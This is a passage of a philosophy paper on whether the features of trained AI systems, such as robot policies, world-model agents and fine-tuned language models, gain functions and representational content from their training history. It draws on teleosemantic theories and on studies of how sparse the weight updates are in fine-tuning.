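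Hundertmark (2023) explains in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that something has a disposition, roughly, if it would behave in a certain way under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve, but it is still soluble because standard conditions don't include the film. During simulated training, a real block on the desk next to the computer would have had no effect on the policy. The policy was already disposed to respond to real blocks only if standard conditions include a connected camera. Hundertmark argues that design and selection plausibly determine which conditions are standard. In this case, design and selection would set different standard conditions, because the engineers planned for a camera but the selection took place without one.

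A broader description of the disposition, as one to respond to whatever produces images of this sort, would include real blocks. But it would also include photographs of blocks, which is the result we were trying to avoid. So the repair covers real blocks only if the engineers' plans help to determine the function. On Butlin's view they do, because the aim of handling real blocks guided the production of the policy. If someone had trained an identical policy for a computer game and later connected it to a robot, it would have only the expedient function of detecting real blocks.

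Millikan's derived functions offer another way to explain new contents. In an example Roloff uses, a honeybee's dance may be one that no bee has performed before, but it still has the function of sending other bees to the nectar whose location it matches. Similarly, if the memory of Hill and colleagues' agent has the function of recording whichever object came with a name, a new record can be about an object that never appeared in training.

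Suppose that this agent controls a real robot, and somebody shows it a real cup and calls it a dax. The new record is about the cup if the memory's function is to record any object presented with a name, but not if its function is to record only virtual objects. A derived function depends on earlier selection, which here involved only virtual objects, so training did not distinguish between these two functions.

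### The first real block

Whether a failure on the real robot counts as a malfunction depends on whether the policy's functions concern virtual or real things. Hundertmark and van den Bos (2024), in *Biological functions and dysfunctions*, propose that functions are selected dispositions and that a trait is dysfunctional if it lacks the dispositions it was selected for. They also propose that dysfunction can come in degrees and can result from the environment. If the functions of the Dactyl policy trained without randomisation concern virtual blocks, it was not dysfunctional when it dropped the real one, because it could still turn virtual blocks. If its functions concern real blocks, it was severely dysfunctional, and the policy with a median of 2 was slightly less so.

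Some philosophers would avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that functions have a history of selection. *Selection is Inescapable* describes an argument by Dong and Piccinini that new mutations and new artefacts clearly have functions although no selection has acted on them. A policy could then have the function of detecting real blocks as soon as it helped a robot pick one up. Hundertmark thinks that theories of content that don't appeal to history face a dilemma. If content depends on what a system can do in its present circumstances, it disappears when circumstances are bad. A robot with a fogged lens would no longer represent blocks, but we would like to say that it is failing to detect them. If content depends on what the system would do under standard conditions, history probably has to determine what those conditions are.

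Training on the real robot would give the policy a history with real blocks, so it could also give the policy new functions, both on Garson and Papineau's account and on Shea's. How much real training would be enough?

Suppose a policy uses two features to estimate how far away a block is. One responds to the block's shadow and the other to its apparent size, and each has a weight of 0.5. Both are reliable in the simulator. The real room has soft lighting, so the shadow is faint and the shadow feature is often wrong. After a few hundred real grasps, training has reduced its weight to 0.1 and raised the size feature's weight to 0.9. Real blocks now help explain why the policy relies mainly on apparent size, although the simulator still explains why it has that feature.

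No particular number of real grasps is needed for a new function to begin. A few dozen could matter a good deal if they led to the removal of a feature that worked only in the simulator, while a thousand would add little if the engineers recorded the results but never used them to change the policy or choose between policies. The hardest case is a feature that works so well on real blocks that training doesn't change it. On Garson's theory, it could still gain a function by outlasting competitors that failed on the same blocks. If it had no competitors, the real grasps would show that it works but do little to explain why the policy has it.

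Engineers can also make real results part of a policy's selection history without training the policy on them. If they try several simulation-trained policies on a real robot hand, keep the best one and adjust the simulator's friction to match what they saw, then real blocks have influenced which features survive. Engineers apply the same coarse kind of selection to policies that copy demonstrations.

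### When the simulator is itself a prediction

A simulator can be learned from recordings instead of written by programmers. Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, first learns a world model from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. The world model predicts what the screen will show next, given what it has shown so far and what the player does. An agent then practises inside these predictions, and its rewards are also predicted. The agent never played the actual game during training, but when tested in it, the agent found diamonds in fewer than one in a hundred games. Finding diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

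In an ordinary simulator, the stored position of a block can show that an image was misleading. A learned world model has no separate record of where the diamonds are, and it produces both the images and the rewards from its own internal activity. Suppose one way of digging works 60 per cent of the time in the game and a second works 20 per cent of the time, but the world model predicts 60 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. Practice inside the model will favour the second way, and any feature that triggers it will be there because of the model's error. The agent's later failures in the game won't correct this unless somebody adds them to the recordings.

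The game still has some influence, because it determined what happened when people dug in the recordings. Like the sensorigraph's recordings of whole lives, these contain the results of other people's actions. Dreamer 4's agent has the further advantage that its own choices affect what it receives next. On Neander's theory, the agent could have the function of detecting the game's diamonds if those diamonds explain why the predictions, and so the features, turned out as they did. Millikan and Papineau would find this harder to accept, because the agent only needed a predicted diamond to succeed in training.

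Google DeepMind later let an agent called SIMA 2 practise in worlds that another network, Genie 3, generates from descriptions. Such a world need not correspond to any particular game or place, so there may be no original that anyone could use to check whether an object in it was where the agent took it to be.

A learned world model can also keep training on data from real things. In 2022, researchers used an earlier version of Dreamer to teach a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour. The policy practised inside the world model's predictions while the robot kept moving and the model kept learning from the results. If the model wrongly predicted that a step would keep the robot upright, the robot fell over, and data from the fall was used to train the model further.

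## Which parts of a pretrained model gain functions from later training?

Most chatbots and robot policies start from a model that has learned to predict text or to match pictures with captions. Developers then train the model further on demonstrations, ratings or rewards. A robot's feature for mugs may therefore have formed long before the robot first tried to grasp one. If only the later training depended on real mugs, that training must have affected the feature in the right way for the feature to have the function of detecting them.

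### Origin and maintenance

Biologists face a similar question about feathers, which may have spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped with flight. Godfrey-Smith (1994) proposed that a trait's function is what natural selection has recently maintained it for, regardless of what first produced it. In *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, Schwartz (1999) gives reasons for this view, namely that we seldom know what selection favoured in the distant past and that it may have favoured something other than the trait's present function. Some eels, for example, stun their prey with electric organs that may have begun as organs for sensing prey.

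By this standard, a feature that formed because it helped match captions could later gain the function of detecting mugs if training on real grasps kept it because it detects them. But a feature can also survive because training left it alone, and we can't tell which has happened from how much its weights changed.

Suppose a weight w is 1 when the later training begins, and at this value the mug feature brings the output exactly to the label. Weight decay shrinks w by 1 per cent at each step. Each step also includes an image of a mug, with the error (w − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. One step then turns w into

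0.99w + 0.2 × (1 − 0.99w),

and w settles at about 0.96. A weight that starts at 1 but has no effect on the output falls to 0.37 after 100 steps, because nothing counteracts the decay. A weight that the engineers have frozen stays at 1. The weight at 0.96 has hardly changed, but training kept it there because of what it did. The frozen weight has changed even less, and would have stayed at 1 whatever it did.

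Schwartz objects that many useful traits in animals may lack the recent history of selection that Godfrey-Smith requires. There may have been no variation for selection to act on, or selection may have maintained the trait for a different effect. Suppose a mutation makes a bird's feathers worse both for flying and for keeping warm. If birds with this mutation die of cold before they can fly, selection has maintained the normal feathers for warmth rather than for flight. Godfrey-Smith accepts that traits might persist through "various kinds of inertia", and that many claims about their functions would then be false.

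Schwartz would instead require that selection favoured a trait for some effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and that this effect has recently made the trait useful. Many traits would then keep their old functions, but a trait couldn't gain a new function without new selection, because selection must at some point have favoured the effect that is now useful.

Engineers produce both of Schwartz's problem cases on purpose. In one, they freeze a model, so its weights don't vary. In the other, they shield part of a model from one kind of error, but training on other kinds of error still maintains that part.

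### A frozen language model

To build Flamingo, engineers connected an image encoder to a language model whose weights they kept fixed, so the later training could not select among those weights. On Garson's theory, which Bourrat (2021) discusses, a feature can gain a function by outlasting its competitors. The fixed weights could not gain a function this way during the later training, because they all stayed whether or not they were useful.

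Training changes the parts that feed images into the language model, and how it changes them depends on how the language model's frozen features respond. If the language model has a feature that makes words like "mug" and "coffee" more probable, training will adjust these parts until pictures of mugs activate that feature. The parts thereby gain the function of activating the feature when a picture shows a mug. The feature is more like part of the environment to which they adapted. This fits the view of Coelho Mollo and Millière that Flamingo only inherits its connection with the world.

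The philosopher Paul Griffiths's version of Godfrey-Smith's theory might assign functions to more frozen features, because it also counts selection that would have occurred if mutations had been as frequent as expected. One could argue that training would have maintained the frozen mug feature if its weights had been free to vary. But Griffiths wrote this clause for species that happen to have had few mutations. Nobody expects frozen weights to vary, so the clause probably doesn't cover them.

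Engineers may also try several frozen language models and keep the one that works best with pictures. This selects among whole models, so it does little to single out any one feature.

### A shielded robot backbone

Now suppose engineers attach a network that generates movements to a vision-language model, known as the backbone. The movement network learns from the results of real grasps, but the engineers stop its error from changing the backbone, which continues to learn from captions. If v is a weight in the backbone, each step changes it by

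−η · dL(captions)/dv

instead of

−η · [dL(captions)/dv + dL(movements)/dv].

Here L(captions) and L(movements) are the two errors. The movement network uses the backbone's features, but the results of its grasps can't affect how those features respond.

Schwartz describes a similar case in mice, involving a gene called Syk. When researchers removed the gene to confirm that it was crucial to the development of certain immune cells, most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because Syk also helps to form blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain Syk for its effect on blood vessels, even though it matters to the immune system too. Likewise, a shielded mug feature helps the robot to grasp but persists because it helps to predict captions. If the feature began to respond to posters of mugs as well, the robot would grasp at more posters, and the failed grasps would not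 correct the feature.

On Godfrey-Smith's theory, then, the shielded feature has no function that derives from grasping. Dretske's 1988 theory suggests that it has one. The pigeon's state already indicated the lit lamp before conditioning. Conditioning gave the state a new function by connecting it to pecking, and did not have to change how it responded to light. In the same way, training on grasps connects the mug feature to the arm because of what the feature indicates. Shea's theory seems to allow this too, since it concerns which internal states explain an outcome that feedback has stabilised, and the feedback need not have altered all of those states. Neander's theory is harder to satisfy, because it requires selection for the feature's own way of responding.

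Caption training explains why the shielded feature responds as it does, but not why it controls an arm, so Dretske has a good reason to count the later training as a source of the feature's function. His reasoning gives much weaker support for counting later training in the case of Flamingo's frozen language model. There, later training gave the mug feature a new cause, pictures, but didn't change its effects on the output. His reasoning doesn't support counting it for SayCan's language model either, because programmers, not training, connected that model's estimates to the robot's choice of skill.

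### How much does later training change?

Robot models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA went through a further stage of training in which the movement error could change the language model's weights as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such models may inherit content from their first training and gain more from the second. But even when training can change every weight, it may leave most of them unchanged.

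Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published language models before and after learning from rewards or preferences. This training left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning on examples left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The researchers then repeated two training runs, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The new models did at least as well as those from the original runs on every test, and matched them in 94 and 90.5 per cent of their weights.

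A model apparently needs to change less to learn from text to which it already assigns a high probability, so rewards may not explain why some training methods leave more weights unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers that it had written itself, about 90 per cent of its weights stayed the same. When they used a preference method with answers unlike those the model would have written, only about 7 per cent stayed the same.

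Later work found that many of the weights seemed unchanged only because of rounding. Computers often store weights in a 16-bit format that is coarser for larger numbers, so a fixed threshold for what counts as a change can give misleading results. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that allows for this and found that between 36 and 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after learning from rewards. For a model called DeepScaleR, it found 53.8 per cent, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed threshold and found 77.4 per cent. *The Path Not Taken* also found that most of the apparent lack of change disappeared with larger training steps. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used more precise 32-bit numbers and got models that performed identically but had no such concentration of unchanged weights.

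In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that in a single training step, about 99 per cent of weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 per cent were unchanged after rounding. A weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. If each step moves the weight by 0.000003, which is typical for this kind of training, it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the rounded value. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weight, in which these small steps add up.

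A weight can look unchanged even though the training signal pushed on it at every step. That alone doesn't mean training maintained it, since the pushes may have been tiny or in random directions. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, 72 per cent of weights never visibly changed, 20 per cent ended with a new value, and 8 per cent changed and then went back. If training maintained some weights against disturbance, we would expect them to change and then return, as that 8 per cent did, but some weights would also return by chance.

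We can also learn little about what the reward depended on from which weights changed. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting point, with different data and methods. In one layer, the changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with about 0.43 by chance. They attribute this extra overlap to the structure of the starting model. Wu and colleagues found that even when two models had the same starting point, their changes were nearly at right angles to each other. These findings are compatible, because two runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated ways. Together, they suggest that a weight may change because of where it sits in the pretrained model.

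### Small changes and unchanged weights

Small changes to many weights can have a large effect when they all shift a score in the same direction. Suppose the score for an answer is the sum of 4,000 weighted activities, each activity is 0.5, and training raises each weight by 0.0005. The score rises by 4,000 × 0.5 × 0.0005 = 1, which multiplies the answer's probability relative to each alternative by about 2.7. Changing a few weights can also have a large effect if they connect an existing feature to an action it did not control before.

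Shenfeld and colleagues provide some evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effects. They trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. The size of the weight changes accounted for between 34 and 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured size. The change in the probabilities the network gave its answers on the new task accounted for 96 per cent.

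An unchanged weight may still be essential to a robot's success, but its usefulness explains why it is still there only if training would have treated a useless weight differently. In their repeated runs, Mukherjee and colleagues held most weights fixed and found that these weights did not need to change. The runs therefore don't show what would have happened if something had disturbed those weights.

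One could test this by slightly damaging a robot model's mug feature before the later training. If training on grasps repaired the feature and equally long training on an unrelated task did not, that would show that grasping can maintain it. If training instead compensated by changing other weights, that would suggest that it maintains the robot's ability to find mugs but not this particular feature. The result might well differ between robots and language models, and all the weight counts above come from language models.

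### Is fine-tuning too marginal?

Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between having content and lacking it. The objection is about performance, not how many weights change. People ask whether language models have meaningful states because the models perform so impressively, and fine-tuning does not explain most of that performance. GPT-3 was a good chatbot before any fine-tuning, and it outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks.

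Grindrod also denies that text prediction supplies the missing functions. A model could learn to continue text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, presumably as well as it does in a real language. Grindrod concludes that theories of mental content are the wrong way to explain how a model's output could be meaningful. Words already have meanings in a community of speakers, and a model's output might be meaningful because the model uses those words, whether or not it has meaningful internal states.

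Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they never meant fine-tuning to explain what language models can do. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a system without them might still produce impressive outputs. In their view, fine-tuning matters because it introduces a standard of success that depends on the facts, even if it adds little to performance.

This is a good reply to the objection as Grindrod states it. If feathers were first for warmth, selection for flight could have given them a new function while leaving most of their structure as it was. But the reply implies a limit on how much content fine-tuning can provide. Suppose the judges rated many answers about medicine and none about Polish cities. The model's feature for Warsaw might then be unchanged, and no rating would have depended on it. Fine-tuning could still have affected it indirectly, by strengthening a general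 tendency to rely on features that track facts over features that track popular mistakes. But it is much less clear that fine-tuning gives a function to a feature affected only in this way than to a feature that the ratings tested.

### Two accidental duplicates

The same reply implies that two models with identical weights can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and use two thought experiments to explain why. In one, an untrained model's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers, but they hold that its states would not be about anything, because nothing connects those states with the world and no past success or failure makes one answer correct and another incorrect. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because the original's training explains why the copy has its weights.

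They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give functions to the accidental duplicate. It could hardly do so by changing the weights, since the duplicate already gives the answers that fine-tuning rewards. A better explanation is that fine-tuning would maintain useful weights. If weight decay or unrelated examples disturbed such a weight, and the ratings led training to restore it, the weight would then be there partly because of what it does. Its accidental origin would not prevent it from having a function, because mutations are also accidents and can produce traits with functions.

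In the other thought experiment, a lucky model reaches the same weights as a fine-tuned one through text prediction alone. Unlike the random duplicate, it has a history of learning, so Coelho Mollo and Millière allow it whatever content text prediction can provide, perhaps about positions in a board game, but no more. A feature for Warsaw might therefore represent the city in the fine-tuned model but only a pattern of word use in the lucky one.

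Engineers could produce a less extreme version of this pair. They could take two copies of a model, freeze a feature in one, and let training on real grasps maintain the same feature in the other. The feature might respond almost identically in both. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, only the maintained feature would gain a function from the grasps, while on Dretske's, both could gain one if the training connected both to the arm. So the choice between these theories matters for robots that engineers could build, not only for impossible coincidences.

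### The model, a module or the whole system

Things other than a feature inside a network can also represent a mug. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2026 that it is an open question whether content in a system with memory and tools belongs to the base model, a module or the whole system. They think a good theory should let us identify which states have content, explain how they can be wrong, and predict what will happen if we alter them.

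Suppose a household robot has a frozen language model, a separate planner and a file of notes. The planner has learned from completed errands to record where things are and to check the file before fetching them. One note reads "mug: top shelf", but somebody has since moved the mug, so the robot reaches for an empty shelf. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the note misrepresents where the mug is, since the planner learned to write and read such notes because errands succeeded when the notes matched where things were. The frozen language model may help turn the note into words, but the errands did not shape it.

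If engineers replaced the language model with another that handled the notes equally well, the note would still be wrong about the mug, and correcting it would still send the robot to the right place. With an untrained planner, however, no part of the robot would have the function of using the note to find anything. The note would still mean in English that the mug is on the top shelf. Grindrod thinks a language model's output can have this kind of meaning without depending on the model's internal states.
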